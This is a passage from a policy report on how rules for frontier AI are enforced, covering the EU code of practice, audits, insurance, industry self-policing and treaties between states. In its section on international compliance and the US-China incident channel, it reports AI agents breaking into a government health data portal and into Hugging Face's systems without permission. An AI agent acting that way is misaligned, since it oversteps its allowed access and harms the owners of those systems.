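Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign the code. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter because it considered the transparency and copyright rules harmful (Outlook Business, 2025). Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act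 (Euronews, 2025). DeepSeek and Alibaba aren't on the list either.

Signing the code mainly changes how the AI Office supervises a company. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the office will focus on whether signatories follow the code. A developer that hasn't signed must report its own measures and explain how they satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the code. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models.

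Signing may also reduce a fine. Article 101 of the Act, which covers fines, requires the European Commission to take commitments under the code into account when it sets the amount. But signing creates no legal presumption that a company complies, as PYMNTS noted.

The possible discount is worth little if a fine is unlikely. The developer in the earlier example has a 20% chance of a $1.5 billion fine. If following the code cut the fine by a tenth, the discount would be worth $30 million. If the chance of a fine were only 1%, the discount would be worth $1.5 million, which might not cover the cost of following the code.

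*AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the code. The accusation is overstated, since Meta has stayed out for more than a year, but companies that decline take on extra work.

In return, signatories accept more specific duties than the Act contains. Under one of these, described in the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a developer must decide who oversees systemic risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance. It must then give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

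The AI Office can also tighten the code by interpreting it. At a July 2026 meeting of the signatories' taskforce, it restricted "marginal risk" clauses, which let a developer accept a danger because other models already pose it. Developers may now use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence, according to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*. Without this limit, every developer could justify lower standards by pointing to another developer's models.

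The obvious way to game the code is to sign it and do as little as possible. The AI Office promised to treat signatories that fall short early on as acting in good faith, and a signatory can withdraw at any time. In November several civil society groups complained to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to verify claims about computing power and test results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Commission at least seems willing to question signatories, since it sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after the July incidents.

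### An audit as a defence in court

California offers developers a small reward for hiring an auditor. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, SB 813 makes an audit that followed the state's standards "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action", according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). A court can consider the audit but doesn't have to rule for the developer. A law firm writing on Mondaq says the provision's exact meaning is unclear and suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

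The clause refers to whether an audit took place, not its result. Read literally, it would let a developer mention an audit that it failed. Doing so probably wouldn't help the developer much, because the person suing could ask for the report. An audit could therefore hurt a developer in court as easily as help it, since the report might list faults that the developer knew about and didn't fix.

Some of the bill's supporters had hoped for more. The law firm Pillsbury thought the 2025 version might give certified developers an affirmative defence, which defeats a claim if the defendant proves certain facts. A 2018 Ohio law already gives this kind of defence to companies that suffer a data breach despite following a recognised cybersecurity standard.

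The argument for stronger protection is that California doesn't require an audit, so the reward has to be large enough to make one worth buying. Suppose a developer has a 10% chance of losing a $500 million lawsuit, which is an expected loss of $50 million, and an audit costs $5 million. If the audit only cuts the chance of losing to 9%, it saves $5 million and the developer breaks even. If it provided a complete defence, it would save $50 million, and every developer would want an audit.

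But complete protection would also remove the reason to take any precaution that the auditor doesn't check. Suppose the same developer could halve its chance of causing the harm by spending $20 million on a safeguard outside the scope of the audit. Without protection, the safeguard would save the developer $25 million in expected damages, which is more than it costs. Complete protection would reduce that saving to zero, so the developer would have no financial reason to buy the safeguard. Victims would also go uncompensated, and developers would have more reason to look for a lenient auditor, because a favourable report would be worth much more.

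Shavell's work implies that lawsuits do little to prevent catastrophes that would bankrupt a developer. Complete protection from liability would therefore mostly remove the threat of damages for smaller harms, where it works best.

A narrower benefit seems more sensible. The law could require plaintiffs to prove more if the developer gave the auditor complete information, fixed the faults in the report, and caused a harm the audit was designed to prevent. Even this would be risky until auditors can detect deliberate deception, which Brundage and colleagues consider currently infeasible.

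### Government contracts

Governments can also refuse to buy from developers that lack certain safeguards. The United States already does this for cloud computing, where a service generally has to pass a security review under a programme called FedRAMP before federal agencies can use it. A similar rule for frontier models could require a current audit, a record of reporting incidents, or tests by CAISI.

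There is some evidence that purchasing rules also influence private customers. In *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (2014), Simcoe and Toffel studied Californian cities that required their own new buildings to meet an environmental standard. Private developers in those cities adopted the standard more often than developers in comparable cities, and more local building professionals trained in it. Government demand for AI audits might likewise increase the supply of trained auditors.

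But the contracts may be too small to change how a frontier developer trains its models. In July 2025 the US Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, that is at most 0.4% of a year's sales. Unless the contract covered the whole company, a developer could also give the government a carefully tested version of its model and everyone else a version with weaker safeguards.

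A government can also use its purchasing power to discourage safeguards. In 2026 the Pentagon banned Anthropic over disagreements about AI safety, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Purchasing conditions often need no new law, which makes them easy to introduce but also easy for the next administration to reverse.

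### Insurance

An insurer that pays for accidents has a financial reason to find out how careful its customers are, unlike an auditor, who gets the same fee whether or not the client later causes harm. An insurer can charge careless companies more, require particular safeguards, or refuse to cover them.

Leaking underground fuel tanks provide unusually good evidence that risk-based insurance pricing can reduce accidents. Michigan used to cover the cost of cleaning up leaks through a public fund that didn't charge riskier owners more. When the state ended this scheme, owners had to turn to private insurers, whose prices depended on the tanks' condition. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, estimated that the change reduced leaks by more than 20%, preventing over 3,000 in eight years.

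The insurers could price that risk because fuel tanks are common and leak fairly often. Insurers have no comparable record of losses for frontier models. They also worry that a single flaw in a popular model could lead thousands of customers to make claims at once, whereas one leaking tank doesn't make others leak.

Many insurers have responded by trying to avoid AI risks. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators to let them exclude AI liabilities, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to do so. The newspaper had reported in October that OpenAI had cover of up to about $300 million for emerging AI risks, although one of its sources disputed the figure. It also reported that OpenAI and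 Anthropic had considered using investors' money to settle claims.

A few specialist firms do sell AI insurance. The start-up AIUC insures AI agents that pass tests against its own safety standard, and Armilla sells policies through the Lloyd's of London market. These products mainly cover businesses for ordinary failures, such as a chatbot giving a customer false information, rather than developers for catastrophes.

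A policy of this size would give even a very attentive insurer little reason to prevent a catastrophe. The developer in the earlier example has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, and a $3 billion safeguard would eliminate that risk. An insurer whose policy pays no more than $300 million expects to lose only $3 million, so it would offer at most a $3 million discount for the safeguard.

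The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires American nuclear operators to have much more cover. Each site needs about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator has to contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. In exchange, the law caps their liability. The shared payments give each operator a reason to care how safely the others run their plants.

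A similar pool for frontier AI would give developers the same reason to watch one another. If eight developers each promised $5 billion, the pool would total $40 billion, enough to cover the losses from a serious cyberattack but only 4% of those from a trillion-dollar catastrophe. A government would also have to make membership compulsory, because otherwise the riskiest developer could decline to join.

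### Laws that begin without fines

Japan's AI Promotion Act, which took full effect in September 2025, creates no fines for developers. It asks businesses to cooperate with government policy and lets officials investigate harmful uses of AI, give guidance and publicise what they find. A company that ignores the guidance risks embarrassment and perhaps a stricter law later, as well as penalties under older laws such as those on privacy and copyright.

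In January 2026 the Japanese government asked X to stop its Grok chatbot from producing sexualised images of real people. X announced restrictions that month. But Britain's media regulator and California's attorney general had also opened investigations, and Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, so X's decision is weak evidence of what Japanese guidance can achieve by itself. The images were also public, so anyone could complain about them, whereas an unsafe internal test would not embarrass a developer until somebody discovered it.

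South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It includes safety duties for models trained with at least 10^26 operations, the same figure as in the American state laws, and requires large foreign companies to appoint a representative in Korea. The government promised not to impose fines for at least a year and set up a help desk to advise companies instead. Officials said they would investigate during this period only in exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths or serious violations of rights.

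Even after the grace period, the maximum fine under Korea's law will be 30 million won (about $20,000), a fiftieth of California's maximum for one violation. The ministry in charge can also order a company to correct or stop a violation, but the penalty for disobeying has the same maximum. The law therefore relies largely on companies' wish to stay on good terms with the government.

Neither law has been in force long enough to show whether frontier developers behave more safely because of it. Korea may eventually allow a useful comparison of their behavior before and after fines begin, although such low fines may not change much. A company can exploit an announced grace period by putting off expensive work until the last few months, and officials who offer help might not notice if they aren't inspecting anyone.

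### How well companies have kept their promises

More evidence exists about promises that no law required companies to make. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies agreed to eight commitments on AI at the White House's request, including testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting their weights from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave each company a point for every indicator it had publicly shown it met by the end of 2024.

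The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

These figures probably understate what companies were doing. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and companies have good reasons not to describe their defences against thieves. Some low scorers also develop few models of their own. The study cannot show whether the high scorers would have done the same work without their promises. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what counts as evidence and require companies to report on their progress, for example after six months.

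At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 20 companies made more demanding promises. They agreed to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. By November 2025, eight of the 20 had not published a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

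Publishing a framework is also easier than writing one that restricts the company. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept, and most used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions like pausing development.

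Most of the researchers work or worked at the campaign group SaferAI, and they chose a high standard for such a young industry. They also scored companies on what they had written, not on what they did. But they found that a company that copied the best commitment from its peers on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. It is hard to blame most of that gap on a lack of technical knowledge, since at least one company had already made each of those commitments. The gap was widest in governance, which covers matters such as internal audits and who can veto a decision.

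More recent ratings suggest that developers have weakened their most demanding promises. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven outside experts graded nine developers in six areas. The institute campaigns against the risks of advanced AI, so it isn't neutral. Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Grades for safety frameworks ranged from B- to F. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development.

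A promise to pause is especially hard for a company to keep alone, because it may lose customers to a rival that doesn't pause. Stelling and colleagues noted that several companies' frameworks already measured risk relative to competitors. They added that when a company revises its framework without explaining why, outsiders can't easily tell a reasonable update from a retreat.

The index also suggests that signing the EU code is a poor guide to a company's wider safety practices. Mistral signed every chapter and came last, while Meta refused to sign and came fourth. According to NDTV, Mistral replied that the index doesn't suit its approach of releasing models for anyone to download and modify. Neither Mistral nor xAI answered the institute's survey, which may have lowered their grades. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores don't certify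 how safely a particular model performs.

Voluntary commitments may have had their greatest effect on legislation. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes, found that state bills which mirrored existing industry practice became law while the strictest ones failed. Legislators could require safety frameworks with little opposition because the leading developers already had them. The California and New York bills both lost their requirements for outside audits, which were a less established practice. Voluntary commitments can therefore make a law easier to pass, but they can also limit what it requires.

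### Two industries that policed themselves

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Later that year American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to raise standards across the industry. Rees (1994) explains in *Hostages of Each Other* how INPO gained real influence over companies that had joined voluntarily.

INPO sends a team to each plant roughly every two years. The team includes experienced staff from other operators, who watch the work for a couple of weeks and are hard to fool. INPO gives the plant a confidential rating. At an annual meeting, the industry's chief executives learn how one another's plants did, so an executive with a poor rating has to face colleagues who know that another accident could ruin them all. Ratings also affect the premiums operators pay to the industry's own insurer.

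The government regulator, the NRC, made this pressure more effective. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, INPO had criticised the management for years with little success. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then sent the company's board a scathing assessment, and the company's two top executives soon left. Peer pressure alone had failed at the worst plant, which fits Bowles's estimate about the most stubborn 5% of firms.

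Nuclear plants became much more reliable after INPO began. A typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than one by the late 1990s. The NRC was also tightening its rules and putting inspectors on site, so nobody can say how much of the improvement INPO caused. INPO's visits failed to prevent the corrosion at Davis-Besse.

In December 1984, gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Four years later the American chemical industry's main trade association launched Responsible Care, a set of principles and codes that every member had to adopt. Through the 1990s members largely reported on their own progress. The association didn't send inspectors, and it expelled nobody for falling short.

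King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared the toxic emissions of members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with those of other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996. Members improved no faster than non-members, and possibly more slowly. Companies with poor records could join and benefit from the programme's reputation while changing little.

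The programme may have done better at preventing accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, estimated that it made accidents at members' plants about two-thirds less likely. The two results could both be right, because an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and kills its staff, while emissions mostly harm the neighbours. A scheme without sanctions may help companies do what is already in their interest but fail where safety costs them more than it saves.

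The Frontier Model Forum is the leading AI companies' main joint body. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. It publishes technical guidance and helps its members share information about threats.

| | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks members | Visiting teams with staff from other operators | Mostly the members themselves | Nobody on the forum's behalf |
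| Cost of a poor record | Embarrassment before other chief executives, higher insurance costs, attention from the regulator | Very little | Very little |
| Government regulator | Can shut a plant | Enforced pollution law, but not the codes | Powers vary by place and are mostly new |
| Competition between members | Weak, since most operators had local monopolies when INPO began | Often direct | Direct and intense |

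The forum is much closer to Responsible Care. Its six members were the six highest scorers in Wang and colleagues' study, but they are also among the largest and richest of the 16 companies, so membership may have had little to do with their scores. The EU's taskforce of signatories does have a regulator behind it, but it meets to settle what the code requires, and its members don't inspect one another.

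Frontier developers share some of the motives that made INPO work. Only a few companies build frontier models, and a catastrophe at one would probably bring much harsher rules for all. But an AI developer could win customers from a rival that had to stop selling its models, whereas a nuclear operator gained nothing when another utility's plant closed. When the Commerce Department's order took Anthropic's models off the market in June, Anthropic's competitors could keep selling theirs.

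Competition also makes INPO's visits hard to copy, because OpenAI is unlikely to let Google's engineers spend two weeks reading its training logs. A joint body could use independent evaluators instead, as Anthropic and OpenAI have already done with METR on a small scale. It could then show every member's chief executive the same ratings, without the technical details, and send them to a regulator that could act on the worst ratings.

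## Compliance between states

A government can ban a developer's models, but no one has similar power over a government that breaks a treaty. Other states can only put pressure on it, and they rarely do so over ordinary breaches. Enforcing rules on frontier AI will need some cooperation between states because incidents cross borders. Australia, for example, said that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

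### Why states seldom punish one another

Chayes and Chayes (1993) pointed out in *On Compliance* that sanctions are costly, hard to organise and often ineffective, so states rarely use them. Retaliation in kind is often pointless too. If one country breaks a pollution treaty, its neighbours gain nothing by polluting more, and doing so would harm every country that had complied.

States rely instead on reports, reviews, negotiation and practical help. Chayes and Chayes thought this reasonable because most governments mean to keep their promises. Governments choose which treaties to join, spend years shaping the terms, and then leave compliance to officials who follow rules out of habit. They admitted that nobody can prove with statistics that most governments mean to comply. It isn't clear, for instance, how to weigh Iraq's respect for its border with Turkey against its invasion of Kuwait.

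They attribute most apparent breaches to vague wording, a lack of capacity, or the time that large economic changes take. A 1972 treaty on missile defence required the United States and the Soviet Union to keep certain radars on the edge of their territory. The Soviet Union put some as far as 400 kilometres from the border, which was arguably allowed, and the United States didn't react. The Soviet Union then built one about 700 kilometres inside the border. Some observers thought the American silence had encouraged this, which suggests that even under a forgiving regime, states should query small breaches early.

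A government's capacity to comply matters most when a treaty aims to change what private companies do. Any government can obey a ban on testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, because it only has to refrain from testing. To comply with a treaty on cutting sulphur dioxide, it has to control power stations and drivers, which takes laws, inspectors and money. A treaty on frontier AI would be more like the sulphur treaty, since governments would be making promises about what companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek do. If a government fell short because it had no one able to test a model, lending it testers would do more good than a sanction.

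### What good compliance proves

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that states mostly keep their treaties without much enforcement, but denied that this makes enforcement unnecessary. They argued that the treaties may simply be easy to keep. They compared this to a school orchestra that cuts its rehearsals by 75% and makes no more mistakes than one in another district. This doesn't show that rehearsals are useless, because the orchestra may have switched to easier music.

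States avoid treaties that they expect somebody to break, so the treaties that exist are disproportionately easy to comply with. Because of this selection effect, a high rate of compliance is weak evidence of how states would treat a more demanding treaty. Downs and colleagues therefore wanted to compare treaties by their "depth", meaning how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

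Deeper treaties are harder to protect. As in Scholz's game, a state gets R each year while both sides cooperate, P while the treaty is suspended, and T in the year it cheats. If the other side responds by suspending the treaty for k years, cheating doesn't pay as long as

T − R ≤ (R − P) × (δ + δ² + … + δᵏ),

where δ is the same discount factor as before. With δ at 0.95, the sum in the second bracket is about 1.85 for a two-year suspension and 19 for a permanent one. In an example by Downs and colleagues, two countries start with tariffs of 100%. Suspending the treaty for two periods is enough to protect a 5% cut in tariffs. Even a permanent suspension can't protect a cut of more than about 37%, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty.

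Trade policy fits this argument well. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the accused country could block a ruling, and members authorised sanctions only once. When members agreed to much deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also created the World Trade Organization, where retaliation could go ahead unless every member objected. Enforcement has weakened again since 2019 because the United States has blocked the appointment of appeal judges.

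The evidence from arms control is less clear. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s set deep limits and had no sanctions. Japan systematically violated it, and the United States built two aircraft carriers about 3,000 tons over the limit. Neither vague wording nor a lack of shipbuilding skill explains these violations. But the treaties that made deep cuts to nuclear and conventional forces around the end of the Cold War worked without formal penalties. Downs and colleagues counted these as possible exceptions, while noting that the Soviet system was collapsing at the time.

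The selection effect is a good reason not to infer from today's treaties that tougher ones would work without sanctions, but it doesn't prove that they would fail. Chayes and Chayes's three causes don't explain every breach. Under the 1999 Gothenburg Protocol on air pollution, for example, the wording was clear, governments had enough time, and states with more political capacity complied no better than the rest.

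### Paris: reminders, help and three names

Article 15 of the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, created a committee of 12 experts to promote compliance. The article requires the committee to be "non-adversarial and non-punitive", and the committee reaffirmed this in July, according to UN Climate Change's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026). The committee can open a case itself when a country fails to submit a climate plan or certain reports. It can then talk to the government, help it find money or expertise, recommend an action plan, and state publicly that the document is missing.

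If a country submits a report with serious and persistent faults, the committee needs that country's consent to take up the matter. In July 2026 its members were still working out what counts as a serious and persistent fault.

Most countries missed the February 2025 deadline for their latest climate plans under the Paris Agreement. The agreement's Implementation and Compliance Committee contacted 171 of them that year, according to the think tank C2ES. The committee's *Report on the 17th meeting* (2026) records that 149 of the 194 parties had submitted plans by 10 July 2026. Twelve countries that owed a plan or a report had never answered the committee's letters, and its members disagreed about whether to name them.

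In September the committee decided to name countries that persistently failed to respond. By the time the annual report came out, only the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Senegal and North Korea were left to name, according to UA.News' *Paris Agreement Committee names three countries without NDCs*. The prospect of publicity may have helped persuade the others to respond, though the committee had also sent reminders and offered to discuss any difficulties.

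This is a respectable record for a body with no penalties, but countries have to do very little to comply. Each must submit a plan but decides for itself how ambitious to make it. Geo News reported in *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026) that current plans would cut emissions by 6% by 2035, while scientists say that limiting warming to 1.5°C requires a cut of about 60%. The United States has left the agreement twice.

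Stronger penalties might not have fixed this. Under the earlier Kyoto Protocol, a country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall later, plus a further 30%. Canada was heading for a large shortfall and withdrew before the penalty could apply.

### Montreal: Russia and the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators. A country can report another country's breach or its own. A committee of ten governments examines the case and makes recommendations to a meeting of all the parties, which can offer help, issue a warning, or suspend some of the country's rights under the treaty. The treaty also restricts trade in these chemicals with countries that haven't joined, and a fund pays developing countries' costs of switching to substitutes.

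Under the Montreal Protocol, developed countries had to stop making CFCs for most purposes by January 1996. Russia, in the middle of an economic collapse, couldn't meet the deadline. In 1995 it joined Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine in a statement warning that they might miss their obligations. *Decision VII/18* of the Meeting of the Parties notes that the protocol's Implementation Committee treated the statement as a formal report by the countries on themselves. Russia and Bulgaria both had seats on the committee when it discussed the statement, according to its *Report of the Implementation Committee* (1995).

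Russia didn't qualify for the developing countries' fund, but the Global Environment Facility (GEF), another international fund, had opened a programme for former communist countries. According to a GEF evaluation, these countries had to ratify a stricter version of the treaty and get the other parties to endorse their plans to qualify. The parties also asked Russia for detailed data on its trade in the chemicals and limited its exports, mostly to other former Soviet states.

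In 1996 Russia broke the Montreal Protocol, as it had predicted. But it reported that it had cut its use of CFCs from 20,990 tonnes to 12,345, a fall of 41% in one year. The Meeting of the Parties welcomed the progress and, in a related decision, kept further aid conditional on further progress. Foreign donors later paid Russian producers to close their plants, adding to $10 million from the Global Environment Facility, according to edie's *Donors commit funds to close Russia's CFC factories*. Russia stopped making CFCs at the end of 2000, about five years late.

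The case fits Chayes and Chayes's account in that Russia lacked the means to comply, admitted it early, and complied once it had help. But the help came with conditions, and a country that ignored them would have lost money and export markets. Since the aid and the pressure came together, it is impossible to say which mattered more.

Downs and colleagues considered the original protocol shallow, because producers were already prepared to make many of the cuts. It became less shallow later. Governments planned in 1987 to halve CFC use, and within five years they had agreed to end it almost entirely. A shallow treaty can therefore become a deep one if substitutes get cheaper and the members keep meeting.

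Compliance with the treaty can also be checked by measuring the atmosphere, which doesn't depend on countries reporting honestly. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, although countries were reporting almost no production. Air samples from South Korea and Japan pointed to eastern China as a major source. The Chinese authorities stepped up enforcement, and emissions fell.

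### The nuclear inspectors and the Security Council

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons don't divert nuclear material to make them. Each country declares its nuclear material. Inspectors compare these declarations with their own measurements, and leave seals and cameras in place between visits. They look for quite small amounts, because the agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. Dai, a political scientist, contrasts this system with most human rights treaties, which have no comparable inspections.

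If the agency's board finds that a country has broken its nuclear safeguards agreement, it reports the case to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force. The inspectors therefore establish the facts and leave any punishment to the council.

In 1992, International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors found that North Korea's plutonium didn't match its declaration. North Korea refused a special inspection, and the agency's board referred it to the UN Security Council in 1993. The council asked North Korea to comply but imposed no sanctions. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and the council imposed sanctions only after the country tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. The board referred Syria to the council in 2011 over a secret reactor, but the council did nothing because its permanent members disagreed.

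Inspectors can also look in the wrong place. Before 1991, the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly inspected Iraq's declared nuclear facilities while Iraq ran a weapons programme elsewhere. The agency responded by asking countries to accept wider access, including to undeclared sites.

### What frontier AI has in common with these problems

| | Paris Agreement | Montreal Protocol | IAEA inspections | Frontier AI |
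|---|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders can measure | Emissions, mostly from each country's own data | Tonnes of each chemical | Kilograms of uranium and plutonium | Computing power fairly well, dangerous abilities only roughly |
| Number of producers | Enormous | Few | Few | Few |
| Visibility of a breach | High for a late plan | Fairly high, from trade records and air samples | High at declared sites, lower at secret ones | High for a huge data centre, low for an unsafe test inside one |
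| Shared interest | Everyone gains if others pay | Strong once substitutes existed | Strong among most states | Strong on avoiding accidents, weak on slowing down |
| Response to a breach | Dialogue, then naming | Aid, warnings, loss of treaty rights | Referral to the Security Council | None agreed |

AI's biggest advantage over nuclear technology for enforcement is that fewer companies make the key goods. Belfield noted in 2024 that each export-controlled nuclear good has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making advanced AI chips depend on one to three companies. Chip factories and data centres are also hard to hide. Belfield thought that by 2030 the largest training run could draw 5 gigawatts, as much as the biggest nuclear power plants produce.

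The weakest part of verifying AI agreements between states is knowing what to measure. A kilogram of plutonium is dangerous whoever owns it, but computing power is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. There is also no equivalent of an air sample that would reveal a careless model test in another country.

How far states share an interest in compliance depends on what they have promised. Both the United States and China would benefit from learning quickly that a cyberattack was an accident, so neither has much reason to break a promise to say so. A promise to pause training would require them to give up much more. If a government thought that cheating for a year would give it a decisive lead, the gain from cheating would be enormous, and the threat to suspend the treaty afterwards might do little to deter it. Such a treaty would need inspections that detect cheating early enough for the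 other side to catch up.

### An IAEA for AI

Belfield proposed an International AI Agency that would promote research, share the benefits of AI and monitor safety. It would grow out of cooperation between national AI institutes and start by testing models. Governments would then agree on safeguards, and the agency would check that each country enforced them on its own developers. Inspections of data centres would come last. An agency like this could verify large training runs and assess the quality of national regulators, but would learn much less about how companies use their models internally.

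A country that broke the rules would lose the ability to import the most advanced chips, which a companion treaty would reserve for countries whose rules the agency had certified. This is a much stronger threat than anything in the Paris Agreement, and it doesn't need the Security Council. But it would act slowly, because a country would keep the chips it already had and could stockpile more before leaving.

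The threat of losing access to chips is weakest against the United States and China, the countries that matter most. The United States designs most of the leading chips, and China is building its own industry to avoid depending on American ones. The nuclear precedent isn't encouraging either. Because both countries are recognised nuclear powers, the IAEA inspects only the civilian facilities they offer. Either country could also veto any Security Council action against itself. Belfield expected agreements of this sort to take years or decades.

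### National institutes and the G7's questionnaire

Governments have started with something far less demanding, an international network of AI safety institutes that several of them formed in 2024. Belfield listed the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Canada and several European members, but not China. The institutes compare methods and have tested models together, which lets a country with few specialists benefit from the work of others, much as Chayes and Chayes would advise. The network can verify what a model does if the developer provides access. It does not oblige its members to meet any particular level of safety, so governments have no such obligation to breach.

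The G7, a group of seven large democracies, agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers in 2023. Since February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, has collected and published companies' answers to a questionnaire about how they follow it. Researchers can compare the answers and notice when a company changes them. But the OECD doesn't inspect companies, and one that gives an evasive answer, or none, faces only embarrassment. The scheme also applies to companies, not governments, so it doesn't commit any government to checking them.

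### The American-Chinese incident channel

President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to hold regular talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The American text uses "SI", for super intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text uses "AI" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The difference is probably only in wording.

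Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the United States and China should each be able to warn the other promptly of serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by Sputnik, Russia's state news agency. In mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after a warning (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

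Experts who spoke to VOA disagreed about what should trigger a warning. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that one should follow when an AI agent gets into websites or other systems in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. If the victim had been Chinese, OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face would have met Triolo's test, but perhaps not Chan's.

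Triolo added that both governments would first need to make their own companies report incidents. American law currently requires this only in some cases. If OpenAI's agents had entered a Chinese company's network in July, the White House might have learned of it from the victim or the newspapers, like everyone else.

The reporting of nuclear accidents is a useful model. The Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986 until a Swedish power plant detected the radiation two days later. Within five months, governments had written a convention that obliges a country to notify others at once of an accident that could send radiation across its borders. The convention has no penalty for failing to notify, but an accident is hard to hide because other countries can detect the radiation. An AI agent also leaves traces, but the victim may not notice them or know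 whose agent it was.

Neither state can use the channel to verify anything, since each hears only what the other chooses to tell it. If one withheld a warning and was found out, the other could stop sharing its own, which would leave both worse off. The channel is still worth having, because a government that mistakes an accident for an attack may retaliate.

### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain will chair the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, in 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reported that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants G20 leaders to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI at their summit on 27 and 28 November that year. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the compact would require that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers disclose risks and report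 incidents quickly, that independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, and that AI serves the public.

The British AI Security Institute will propose technical standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries, which would help governments that want to comply but lack the staff. The promised independent checks would go further than the G7's questionnaire if the compact specifies who does the checking and gives them access. Burnham hasn't said what would follow a breach. The G20 works by consensus and has no inspectors or court, so the consequence would probably be criticism from other members.

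Consensus also gives every member an effective veto. In September, according to AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. He agreed to the channel with China that same month, but a text that both Washington and Beijing will sign is still likely to be shallow.

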